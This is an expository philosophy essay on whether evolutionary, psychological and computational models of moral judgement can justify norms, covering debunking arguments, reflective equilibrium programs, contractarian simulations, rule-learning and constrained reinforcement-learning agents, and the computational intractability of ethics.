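The table shows what someone would have to add to justify a verdict from each family of models.

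| What the model explains | Missing premise | A case where the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| **How a habit spread through a population** | What evolved is right | Populations can also evolve into the trap where greedy players live off modest ones |
| **How rewards or examples produced a verdict** | What was rewarded, or what the crowd approved, is right | Parents can praise bullying, and a crowd can approve of slavery |
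| **How an appraisal produced guilt or disgust** | What feels wrong is wrong | A person raised to despise another caste may feel disgust at eating with its members |

Few people would defend these premises as they stand. A more careful and plausible version is that an act is wrong if it would upset people who were calm, well informed and impartial, but requiring impartiality adds a moral standard that no fact about emotion supplies.

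### Morality as a biological function

The most serious attempt to derive norms from facts relies on function. A heart that can't pump blood isn't working as it should, and cardiologists can say so without a moral theory. If morality also has a function, there may be facts about whether a norm works as it should.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has proposed that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. This theory is descriptive, and the models of fairness and reputation fit it well. To use it to justify a norm, someone would have to add that a norm is correct if it solves such a problem.

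Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, defends a bridge of this general kind but bases it on biological function as a whole, not just cooperation. On Casebeer's account, moral claims are claims about proper function, and recent evolutionary history partly determines what functions people have. Some facts about function settle what a person ought to do, while others only narrow the options. People are morally free to choose as they like when the choice affects no function.

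Philosophers have usually answered such proposals with G. E. Moore's open question argument. Someone can know that an act serves a biological function and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so being good can't be the same thing as serving that function. Casebeer replies that the argument relies on a sharp distinction between truths about the meanings of words and truths about the world, which W. V. O. Quine had rejected. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water and H₂O are the same thing.

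This reply succeeds against Moore, since an open question doesn't rule out an identity, but it doesn't show that the identity holds. Casebeer writes that moral conclusions "follow deductively from properly construed non-normative premises", which is true only if moral terms refer to functions. That claim connects the premises to the conclusions, so it needs support. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained how water behaves. But the obvious way to support Casebeer's identity is to show that it gives the right verdicts, and checking this requires some prior view of which verdicts are right.

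Cooperation is a doubtful standard when judged this way. Suppose 80 villagers force 20 outsiders to dig a canal. Each villager gains 3 units of well-being and each outsider loses 5. The villagers take turns guarding the diggers, praising those who turn up for duty and shunning those who don't. This norm solves a real problem of cooperation, but it is part of a system of forced labour.

A defender could reply that the outsiders' losses count too, but the villagers gain 240 units and the outsiders lose 100, so there is still a net gain of 140. To condemn the arrangement, the defender has to say that cooperation must be fair or voluntary, which is a moral premise.

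The psychologist Joshua Greene argues in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) that moral intuitions guide cooperation within a group reasonably well but are unreliable in conflicts between groups with different interests and values. If so, a norm can serve the function it evolved for and still make people worse at dealing fairly with outsiders.

Casebeer draws much more attractive conclusions, including that people should relieve suffering, tell the truth and organise society democratically. But people have also spent much of their history living in hierarchies and fighting wars, so recent evolutionary history probably supports less attractive functions as well, and we can't choose between them on biological grounds alone.

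### The same facts as grounds for doubt

Other philosophers have used evolutionary explanations to cast doubt on moral judgements. They often argue against moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist thinks slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful reflection.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. No culture is built on the opposite judgements, such as that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Creatures with those values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed or fed them.

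In Street's account, earlier generations inherited basic tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding one's young, rather than moral opinions. People later built their considered judgements on these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that circumstances demanded killing another male's offspring, and our moral views would presumably be very different. Street admits that this history is speculative and makes the argument conditional on its being roughly right.

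Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truths. Street argues that if the two are unrelated, we could reach those truths only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat.

People can reflect on their values and change them, but Street argues that if selection distorted all the value judgements they started with, reflection would not remove the distortion. Reflection, on her account, consists of testing some value judgements against others, so people would be correcting bad judgements with other bad judgements.

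Realists can instead claim that the evolutionary pressures on our values are related to moral truths, because ancestors who recognised those truths survived better. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science, because a rival account is clearer and assumes less. On the rival account, certain value judgements helped people survive by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. For example, looking after one's children spreads one's genes whether or not there is an independent truth that one ought to do it.

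Evolutionary game models fit Street's argument fairly well. The replicator dynamics contain no term for whether a strategy is fair, so a habit of equal division could spread without anyone perceiving a moral fact.

Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. If moral truths depend in some way on our attitudes, that would explain how evolution shaped both. The philosopher Richard Joyce uses similar premises to argue that all our moral judgements are unjustified. This is a weaker claim than saying they are false, because an unjustified judgement can still be true.

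Neither argument breaks Hume's rule. Both need a premise about what there is good reason to believe, roughly that people shouldn't rely on a belief they would hold whether or not it was true. That premise is normative but not moral.

### Has evolution pushed us towards the truth by accident?

The philosopher David Enoch defends realism without claiming that our ancestors perceived moral truths. Enoch's explanation has three steps:

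1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured values that led people to survive.
3. So selection pushed people towards valuing something that really is good.

On Enoch's view, the goodness of survival explains why our moral beliefs tend to agree with the moral truth, though neither caused the other. Street compares evolution's influence on those beliefs to wind pushing a boat bound for Bermuda, and Enoch's account explains why the wind happens to blow in the right direction.

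Critics object that the first step of Enoch's argument is itself a value judgement, which selection would have produced whether or not it was true. A sceptic who doubts all such judgements won't accept it. This objection is fair if Enoch is trying to persuade the sceptic. It is less damaging if the aim is only to show that realists can hold a consistent picture of themselves, because relying on value judgements to assess value judgements is like using our eyes to find out how well eyes work, which we also have to do.

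Even on that reading, the explanation covers only part of morality. Selection favoured traits that helped individuals and their relatives survive. That could explain why we are right to value our own lives and our children's, but not why we would be right about what we owe to distant strangers.

Realists can also defend the tracking account, as Artiga (2015) does in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, which argues that the three main objections to the account are flawed. T. M. Scanlon's realism does not rely on tracking, but *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that it faces a different form of the dilemma.

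### Does the argument undermine too much?

Evolution also shaped our ability to count and to judge evidence. Berker (2009) observes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that a crude evolutionary argument against moral judgement would therefore cast doubt on mathematics and science too, including the science it relies on.

Street and Joyce have an answer in the case of arithmetic. Suppose two lions enter a cave and one comes out. An ancestor who thought the cave was now empty might have walked in and died, because one lion was still there. The best explanation of why correct subtraction helped our ancestors mentions the true number of lions, but the explanation of why loving one's children helped them doesn't mention any moral truth.

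This answer is harder to give for beliefs about reasons. Evolution may be part of why most people think good evidence is a reason to believe something. Following the evidence helped our ancestors avoid lions, but it would have helped them whether or not it was independently true that people *ought* to follow it. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street's argument: if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, a conclusion many people find incredible.

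The response is more damaging to Joyce than to Street. If Joyce's reasoning also shows that our judgements about evidence are unjustified, nobody is justified in accepting that reasoning. Street could conclude that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too, which is strange but not self-defeating.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

A debunking argument with a narrower target can avoid this difficulty. Greene doesn't reject moral judgement in general, only certain automatic reactions in certain situations. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, sets out a version that Greene published in 2014:

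1. When a problem is unfamiliar, we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotional reactions.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Emotional reactions produce typically deontological judgements, such as that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, while conscious reasoning produces typically consequentialist ones.
4. So when a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should trust consequentialist judgements more.

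Greene compares automatic reactions to a camera's preset modes, which are quick and usually adequate but don't suit every scene. Reasoning is like manual mode, which is slower and easier to get wrong but can handle new conditions. Greene counts a problem as unfamiliar if we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it, and suggests climate change and global poverty as examples.

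In 2017 Greene restated the worry in terms of learning. Good intuitions require good data, meaning cases that represent those a person will face later, and good training, meaning feedback that matches the person's values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at an ice hole in Manitoba. An instructor who praised every catch would be of little use to someone who wanted to fish sustainably.

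Any aversion to pushing that people have acquired through model-free learning comes from cases in which pushing saved nobody, so those cases are poor data for judging the footbridge case, where pushing would save lives. In Greene's phrase, such intuitions "give the right answers to the wrong questions". In public controversies, the problem is often how people were trained, because each side's upbringing has rewarded that side's view.

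Dale objects that "unfamiliar" is too vague for the first version of the argument, because almost every decision mixes old elements with new ones. Greene treats driving a car for the first time as unfamiliar, yet a new driver has already learned to judge distances, ridden in cars and played with toy ones. Greene also says that culture has taught people to fear guns, though guns too are a recent invention.

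Greene could answer that familiarity comes in degrees, and that we should trust our intuitions more when a problem is more familiar. This is reasonable, but he would have to say which differences matter. The footbridge case involves a killing, which is as familiar as any moral problem, and an improbable guarantee that the man's body will stop the trolley. Whether our reaction is mistaken depends on which of these features should determine our verdict.

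### Berker's objection

Before the argument about unfamiliar problems appeared, Berker criticised an earlier one by Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Their central claims were that deontological intuitions respond to whether harm is "up close and personal" and that this makes no moral difference. Singer said it doesn't matter that someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago.

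Berker first doubts that personal harm triggers these intuitions. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are on a giant turntable in the trolley's path, and the only way to move them is to swing the turntable round, killing a bystander. This is violent and close, but people tend to accept it. Greene later agreed that his first way of distinguishing personal from impersonal dilemmas "does not work". When other researchers asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas from Greene's early brain-scanning experiments, a majority found a clear choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones.

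Even with a better account of what triggers the intuitions, someone would still have to judge whether the trigger is morally relevant, and brain scans can't settle that. Greene and Singer accept that they need a premise about moral relevance, but Berker argues that their conclusion then rests entirely on it. Their argument would be no less convincing without the word "emotional". The old disagreement would also remain, because a deontologist could argue in the same way that consequentialist intuitions ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gains nothing from the rescue.

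The argument about unfamiliar problems also depends on moral judgements, even though it concerns reliability and not moral relevance. A reliable process is one that usually gives right answers, so testing whether reasoning beats intuition on unfamiliar moral problems requires knowing the right answers to at least some of them. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, warn that this can become circular if people call a process reliable because of its verdicts and then defend the verdicts by citing the process.

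Greene's condition about training makes the dependence on values explicit, because feedback is good only if it matches the values of whoever is judging. Berker's objection therefore applies to the newer argument too, although empirical work contributes more to that argument. Few people would have suspected, before the research, that a judgement about a runaway trolley might depend on what usually happens in playgrounds. Berker accepts that science can help in this way, by providing clues about what a judgement responds to.

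### Can experience make an intuition trustworthy?

Railton gives a more favourable account of intuition in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), which treats emotional reactions as products of a flexible learning system rather than fixed reflexes. In one example, a defence lawyer has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She couldn't have explained the feeling at first, but it drew on what she had learned from years of watching juries.

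Railton applies the same idea to a well-known story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use several forms of contraception and feel closer afterwards. People condemn them but struggle to say why, and some psychologists take this as a sign that the judgement has no rational basis. Railton replies that the couple took a serious risk with their relationship, even though it turned out well. People who condemn them may have intuitively registered that risk without being able to put it into words.

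In *Moral Learning*, Railton cites research on rats to show how much this kind of learning can achieve. A rat that has explored a maze builds an internal map of it. While the rat rests, its brain activity traces routes through the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. Railton thinks that people build similar models of their social world, partly by imagining how others feel, and that these models can lead them to criticise the norms they grew up with.

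This is a good reason not to dismiss an intuition just because it is quick or emotional. But the lawyer's case is easier than most moral cases, because she eventually learns from the jury's verdict whether she was right. An experienced nurse may likewise sense that a visitor is mistreating a patient, and later learn that she was right. Both have learned to detect facts, but a person who judges that eating meat is wrong gets no comparable feedback. The closest substitute is other people's reactions, which may only reflect a local prejudice.

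Railton answers by identifying standards that people share across moral theories. Moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, should not rest on anyone's special authority, should guide action, and should treat harm and benefit as relevant. Intuitions that have developed under these standards have some claim to be evidence. The nurse's suspicion counts morally because mistreatment harms the patient, and people in almost every moral tradition agree that harm matters.

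These standards are modest but still normative, so Railton's case doesn't cross Hume's gap either. It also leaves a lot open. The villagers with the canal could be perfectly consistent. They lack impartiality towards the diggers, which is what people who defend such arrangements tend to dispute.

Greene and Railton disagree less than their titles suggest. Railton accepts that intuitions give only provisional support and can be no more reliable than the experience behind them. Greene accepts that intuitions often reflect real learning, but thinks people trust them far too much in the hard cases that moral philosophy is meant to solve. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* sides with Greene on method, and argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition should give reasons for trusting it. That seems right for contested cases, but it would be strange to demand such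 reasons from someone who recoils from torturing a child.

### Which inferences survive

An explanation can weaken a moral judgement by showing that it depends on something irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of judging people's conduct by their race. The argument against such a judgement needs a descriptive premise, that race affected it, and a normative one, that race shouldn't affect it. Hardly anyone disputes the normative premise, so discovering that race affected the judgement matters. The same argument applies to language models whose ranking of wrongs changes with the order of the options.

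Demaree-Cotton and Kahane add that psychological explanations are more useful here than purely neural ones. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, might reflect a sound reaction to cruelty in one case and hostility to outsiders in another. Computational models are useful in this way when they specify which features of a case affect the verdict, because people can then ask whether those features should matter.

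Explaining why people share a moral judgement can also change how much their agreement supports it. Ten newspapers that copied one report provide no more evidence than the report itself. Similarly, if people everywhere favour their own group because of a single inherited tendency, their agreement adds little support. Agreement among people with different upbringings and interests adds more, provided that their experience could have corrected their mistakes.

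The normative premise can even decide whether an explanation counts for or against a judgement. Evolution probably explains much of our conviction that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Someone who thinks genetic relatedness has no moral importance will see this as a reason to distrust the conviction, while someone who thinks close bonds between parents and children are among the most valuable things in life will see evolution as the reason we can appreciate them. Even if these two people agreed about every detail of the biology, they would still have to argue about the value of family ties. *Experiments In Vivo, In Vitro, and In Cathedra* (2014) explains that nobody can determine a fact's moral significance without asking whether there is a case for giving it that significance.

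## Ways of building reasons into a model

An explanation of a moral judgement cannot justify it without a normative premise, but a modeller can choose a premise openly and build the model around it. The premise might be that principles and judgements should fit together, or that a norm is justified if self-interested people would agree to it. Some researchers have instead given learning agents reasons or duties directly. Whichever method researchers use, some moral problems would take any computer too long to solve.

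### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The usual way to justify a view in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people start from considered judgements, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, arguments and background theories from fields such as psychology.

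Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium. It expresses moral principles as formulas or code, and moral judgements as statistics from representative samples of experts and the public. In their hypothetical example, a program gives donated kidneys to the patients in the best general health. Tests show that this disadvantages poorer patients, because they tend to have more illnesses. The researchers revise and retest the rule until it agrees with people's judgements.

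Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a program that carries out this kind of revision. Their main example uses seven abstract sentences, two of which are rival principles. Kidney cases can fit the same pattern:

| Judgement | "Longest wait first" | "Healthiest first" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann should get the kidney** (she has waited longer than an equally healthy rival) | Yes | No verdict |
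| **Ben should get the kidney** (he has waited longer than a healthier rival) | Yes | No |
| **Cara should get the kidney** (she has waited longer and is healthier) | Yes | Yes |
| **Dan should get the kidney** (he is healthier, but his rival has waited longer) | No | Yes |
| **Eve should get the kidney** (she is healthier than a rival who has waited as long) | No verdict | Yes |

Suppose someone believes in "healthiest first" but also thinks that Ann, Ben and Cara should get the kidney in their respective cases. The judgement about Ben contradicts the principle. The program scores each position on how well its principles account for its judgements, how much it covers with few principles, and how close its judgements stay to the original ones. It picks the best principles for the current judgements, then the best judgements for those principles, and repeats until nothing changes. Here it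 drops "healthiest first" and adopts "longest wait first", which accounts for all three judgements. The new principle also implies that Dan shouldn't get the kidney, so the program adds that judgement.

Now suppose someone starts with no principle and thinks that all five patients should get the kidney. Two final positions score equally well. The person can either adopt "longest wait first" and refuse Dan, or adopt "healthiest first" and refuse Ben. Random choices in the program determine which position it reaches, so we can't tell from coherence alone whether Ben or Dan has the better claim.

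The outcome also depends on how much weight each part of the score gets. Beisbart and colleagues gave 10% of the weight to staying close to the original judgements and 55% to simplicity. With these weights, the program reached a position with the highest possible score from 95% of 500 random starting points. More weight on the original judgements would make the method more conservative.

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes simulations by Andreas Freivogel in which people who started from different views moved closer together but seldom reached the same position.

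The method's normative premise is that considered judgements deserve some initial trust and that coherence adds to their support. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that the method seemed only to reshuffle people's prejudices. A panel that cared little about poorer patients, for example, might see no reason to revise the original kidney rule. Defenders can reply that, under the wide version, the panel would face arguments against its view. This makes prejudice harder to maintain, but a panel that found those arguments unconvincing could still reach equilibrium.

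Awad and colleagues present a research programme whose practical steps, they acknowledge, "remain to be determined". When experts and the public disagree, reflective equilibrium requires someone to give way but doesn't determine who. For example, a German commission ruled that self-driving cars must not take victims' ages into account, while surveys found that the public would typically spare the young.

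Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that make a model's answers more coherent, and links coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is useful evidence where someone can check the answers independently, but nobody can check the verdict on Ben that way.

### What self-interested people would agree to

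Contractarians start from self-interest rather than moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people are mainly self-interested, and that working out how best to serve their own interests will lead them to act morally. David Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* starts from situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone loses out if each person directly pursues their own interest. Gauthier argues that rational people would therefore agree to limit that pursuit, and that morality consists of the limits they would accept.

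Danielson's conditional cooperators accept a limit of this kind, since they cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return. Simulation can test whether accepting it benefits them. Suppose these agents always recognise each other but sometimes mistake a defector for a cooperator. With the payoffs from Axelrod's game, and half the population cooperating conditionally, they score higher than defectors if they make this mistake less than 40% of the time. If only a tenth of the population cooperates conditionally, the threshold falls to about 15%. Whether a selfish person has reason to accept the norm therefore depends on how many others already follow it and how well defectors can pass as cooperators.

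A norm can spread even if people would not have agreed to it. When one group always demands two thirds of the cake from another, the arrangement can be stable even though the second group would have rejected it in a fair negotiation. A norm that people would agree to can also fail to spread. Players caught in the greedy–modest trap would all gain by agreeing to demand half, but that norm can't spread among them if they meet at random. An evolutionary simulation is therefore poor evidence about what people would agree to unless it also represents the negotiation.

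A more serious objection is that justice, if it consists of what the parties agree to, seems to offer no protection to those with nothing to bargain with. Gauthier accepts that animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations are not parties to the agreement, because they offer able adults no benefit that those adults couldn't get without them.

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Peter Vanderschraaf replies that rules can benefit everyone who contributes without excluding people who can't. For example, suppose two farmers each gain 3 a month by trading with each other, and helping a disabled neighbour takes 1 from each of them. Their rule is to trade only with someone who helps the neighbour. A farmer who stops helping saves 1 but loses the 3 from trading, so self-interest keeps them both helping.

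But the farmers could also trade without helping anyone, which would be just as stable and leave each with 3 a month instead of 2. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* argues that Vanderschraaf's convention of helping isn't mutually advantageous. On Hume's theory, it creates obligations of humanity but not of justice.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes two complaints. One is that such a theory can't protect vulnerable people, which a single working model is enough to refute. The other is that it doesn't guarantee their protection. The farmers' case supports this second complaint, because whether the neighbour gets help depends on which rule the farmers happen to follow. Anyone who thinks the farmers owe the neighbour help under either rule is relying on a moral premise that contractarianism doesn't supply.

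### Learning from a stated reason

An agent trained with moral rewards learns which acts score well, but the score doesn't show the reasons an act was right or wrong. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that receives those reasons as feedback. The agent is a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge or fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them.

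The robot's moral knowledge consists of defeasible rules, each linking a fact to a duty that a higher-priority rule can override. The design follows one correction through these steps:

1. The robot has no rule about people in the water, so it passes someone who is drowning and continues its delivery.
2. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells the robot that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue.
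3. The robot adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them".
4. The next time someone falls in, the robot applies the rule, interrupts its delivery and switches to a part of the program trained to carry out rescues.

One correction can therefore apply to every later case with the same relevant fact. If the robot were only told "wrong", it would have to work out whether the problem was the drowning person, the parcel or the time of day. The rule also produces the rescue, so the robot's explanation is true if it cites the person in the water as its reason, which can't be assumed of a language model's explanations.

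Suppose the robot has also learned not to push people off the bridge, and someone is blocking its way to a drowning person. It can't obey both rules, and further feedback teaches it which has priority. In Dargasz's example the rescue takes priority, and she suggests the robot would arguably be reasoning soundly if it pushed the bystander in. Many people who condemn pushing the man in the footbridge case would disagree, though here the robot might be able to rescue the bystander afterwards. A judge who disagreed could teach the robot the opposite priority just as easily.

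The normative premise is that the judge gives good reasons. Dargasz built a prototype that learned rules from feedback and acted on the resulting duties in simulated bridge worlds. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the results show that the robot can learn reasons from a consistent teacher, but not how it would cope with people who contradict each other or forget to mention something important.

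### Duties that limit what an agent learns

A designer who knows which duties an agent should obey can write them down in advance. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) express duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The agent gets a reward for doing its job well, but may choose only among ways of doing it that satisfy the duties.

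One of their examples is a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medicine, helps them shower and makes breakfast. A reward for speed might lead it to serve breakfast before the shower, even though the person expects it afterwards. If the designer only subtracted points for the wrong order, the robot could still score higher that way if it saved enough time. A constraint rules out the wrong order no matter how much time it would save.

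Makarova and Abbas's algorithm repeatedly improves the agent's policy while keeping it within the constraint. For example, a robot might have to fetch medicine quickly but knock before it enters a bedroom. Makarova and Abbas proved that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best permitted policy.

| | Doesn't knock | Knocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes along the corridor** | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
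| **Goes through the bedroom** | 3 minutes, but forbidden | 4 minutes |

A robot that starts in the corridor without knocking, and changes only one choice at a time, will stay in the corridor. Knocking alone makes it slower, and entering the bedroom without knocking breaks the rule. It never finds the permitted four-minute route, which requires both knocking and entering the bedroom.

The duties can also involve probabilities. A designer might require the robot to respect someone's privacy with a probability of at least 0.99. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often base such thresholds on how frequently components fail. Failure rates show what a robot can achieve, but not whether one intrusion in a hundred is morally acceptable.

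This method depends on the designer having chosen the right duties. Makarova and Abbas's logic also requires a measure of value separate from the reward for the job, because it defines what an agent ought to do as whatever its best available actions would bring about, and ranks those actions by expected value. They ran the algorithm on small sample problems and left conflicts between duties for later work, so it doesn't yet handle the cases for which Dargasz's robot learns priorities.

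### Problems too large to solve

Allen and colleagues argued in 2006 that key ethical principles seemed computationally intractable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Stenseke examined this claim more precisely using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger.

Stenseke illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar, but an aid agency choosing which projects to fund faces it too. If each project's value didn't depend on the others, the agency could assess them one at a time, and doubling the number of projects would only double the work. But a clinic may be worth much more if the village also gets a road, so the agency has to assess combinations. With n projects there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or more than a billion for 30 projects. A computer that assessed a billion combinations per second would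 need about 37 years for 60 projects and 40 trillion years for 100.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. A problem whose steps grow exponentially, like the agency's, is intractable. Stenseke found such difficulties in all three main traditions in ethics. Consequentialists have to compare combinations of acts and infer their effects under uncertainty. People who follow rules may have to predict how others will respond, and some questions in logic are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. An agent that learns virtues may need more examples than it can ever get.

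Stenseke's conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible" is convincing if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every problem, but these results concern the hardest cases. No one needs to compare a billion combinations to see that an aid agency shouldn't spend its whole budget on a party for its directors. A machine could make good decisions most of the time without always finding the best one.

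### Looking wide or looking ahead

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe how an agent might use its limited computing power. Breadth, b, is the number of individuals or groups the agent distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplified model, the cost of a decision is

αb + βbHᵖ

where α, β and p are constants. If all three equal 1 and the agent has a budget of 120, it can look 2 steps ahead with a breadth of 40, or 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 10. More breadth always means less depth on a fixed budget.

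Their worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two sides. A moderator can penalise only the extremists, or the connector as well. Penalties reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. The table shows the total value of each option; values closer to zero are better.

| How far the moderator looks ahead | Penalise the extremists | Penalise the connector too |
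|---|---|---|
| **2 steps** | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| **10 steps** | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| **No limit** | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead penalises the connector because they don't foresee the later backlash. This choice is about 0.32 worse than the best option, a loss Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. A moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as a single group can't penalise the extremists alone, so they have the same loss however far ahead they look.

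Two moderators with the same values could therefore disagree just because one looks further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues also treat ethical theories as different ways to save effort. On their account, utilitarians include many people, deontologists rule out some options before comparing the rest, and virtuous people rely on habits that need no calculation at the time.

They say they aren't arguing for any particular ethical theory, but their measure of regret defines the ideal choice as the one that produces the most welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. A deontologist who refuses to kill one person to save five isn't trying to approximate that ideal. People who care about future generations may also object to the discount, which in the example gives welfare ten steps ahead about 35% of the weight of present welfare. The model can show how well a strategy serves a moral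 aim, but the aim itself needs a separate justification.

### Can a norm bind someone who can't compute it?

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The aid agency can't find out which of its trillions of combinations is best, but it could still fund that one, because it only has to send the money. The principle therefore doesn't rule out a duty to fund the best combination.

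If a child is locked in a safe that opens with a six-digit code, a passer-by who doesn't know the code is still physically able to enter it. Entering it would be the best thing to do, but nobody would blame the passer-by for failing to guess it. People would blame a passer-by who didn't try to get help. Similarly, an intractable norm can determine which act would be best without being a fair basis for blame or a usable instruction.

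An agent still needs a norm it can follow, and the obvious candidate is to make a reasonable effort to find a good option. An agent can't use Kanwal and colleagues' measure of regret to decide how much effort is enough, because calculating it requires knowing the best option. They could calculate it in their example because the network had only five people. In a larger problem, an agent can compare the options it has found, and for some problems mathematicians can prove that a shortcut always comes within a certain distance of the best answer. Otherwise, people have to decide how long to search based on what is at stake and how much time they have.

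The answer also depends on who is searching. A hospital whose computer can compare a million kidney allocations in a minute has less excuse for a bad allocation than a doctor working alone with a list of patients.
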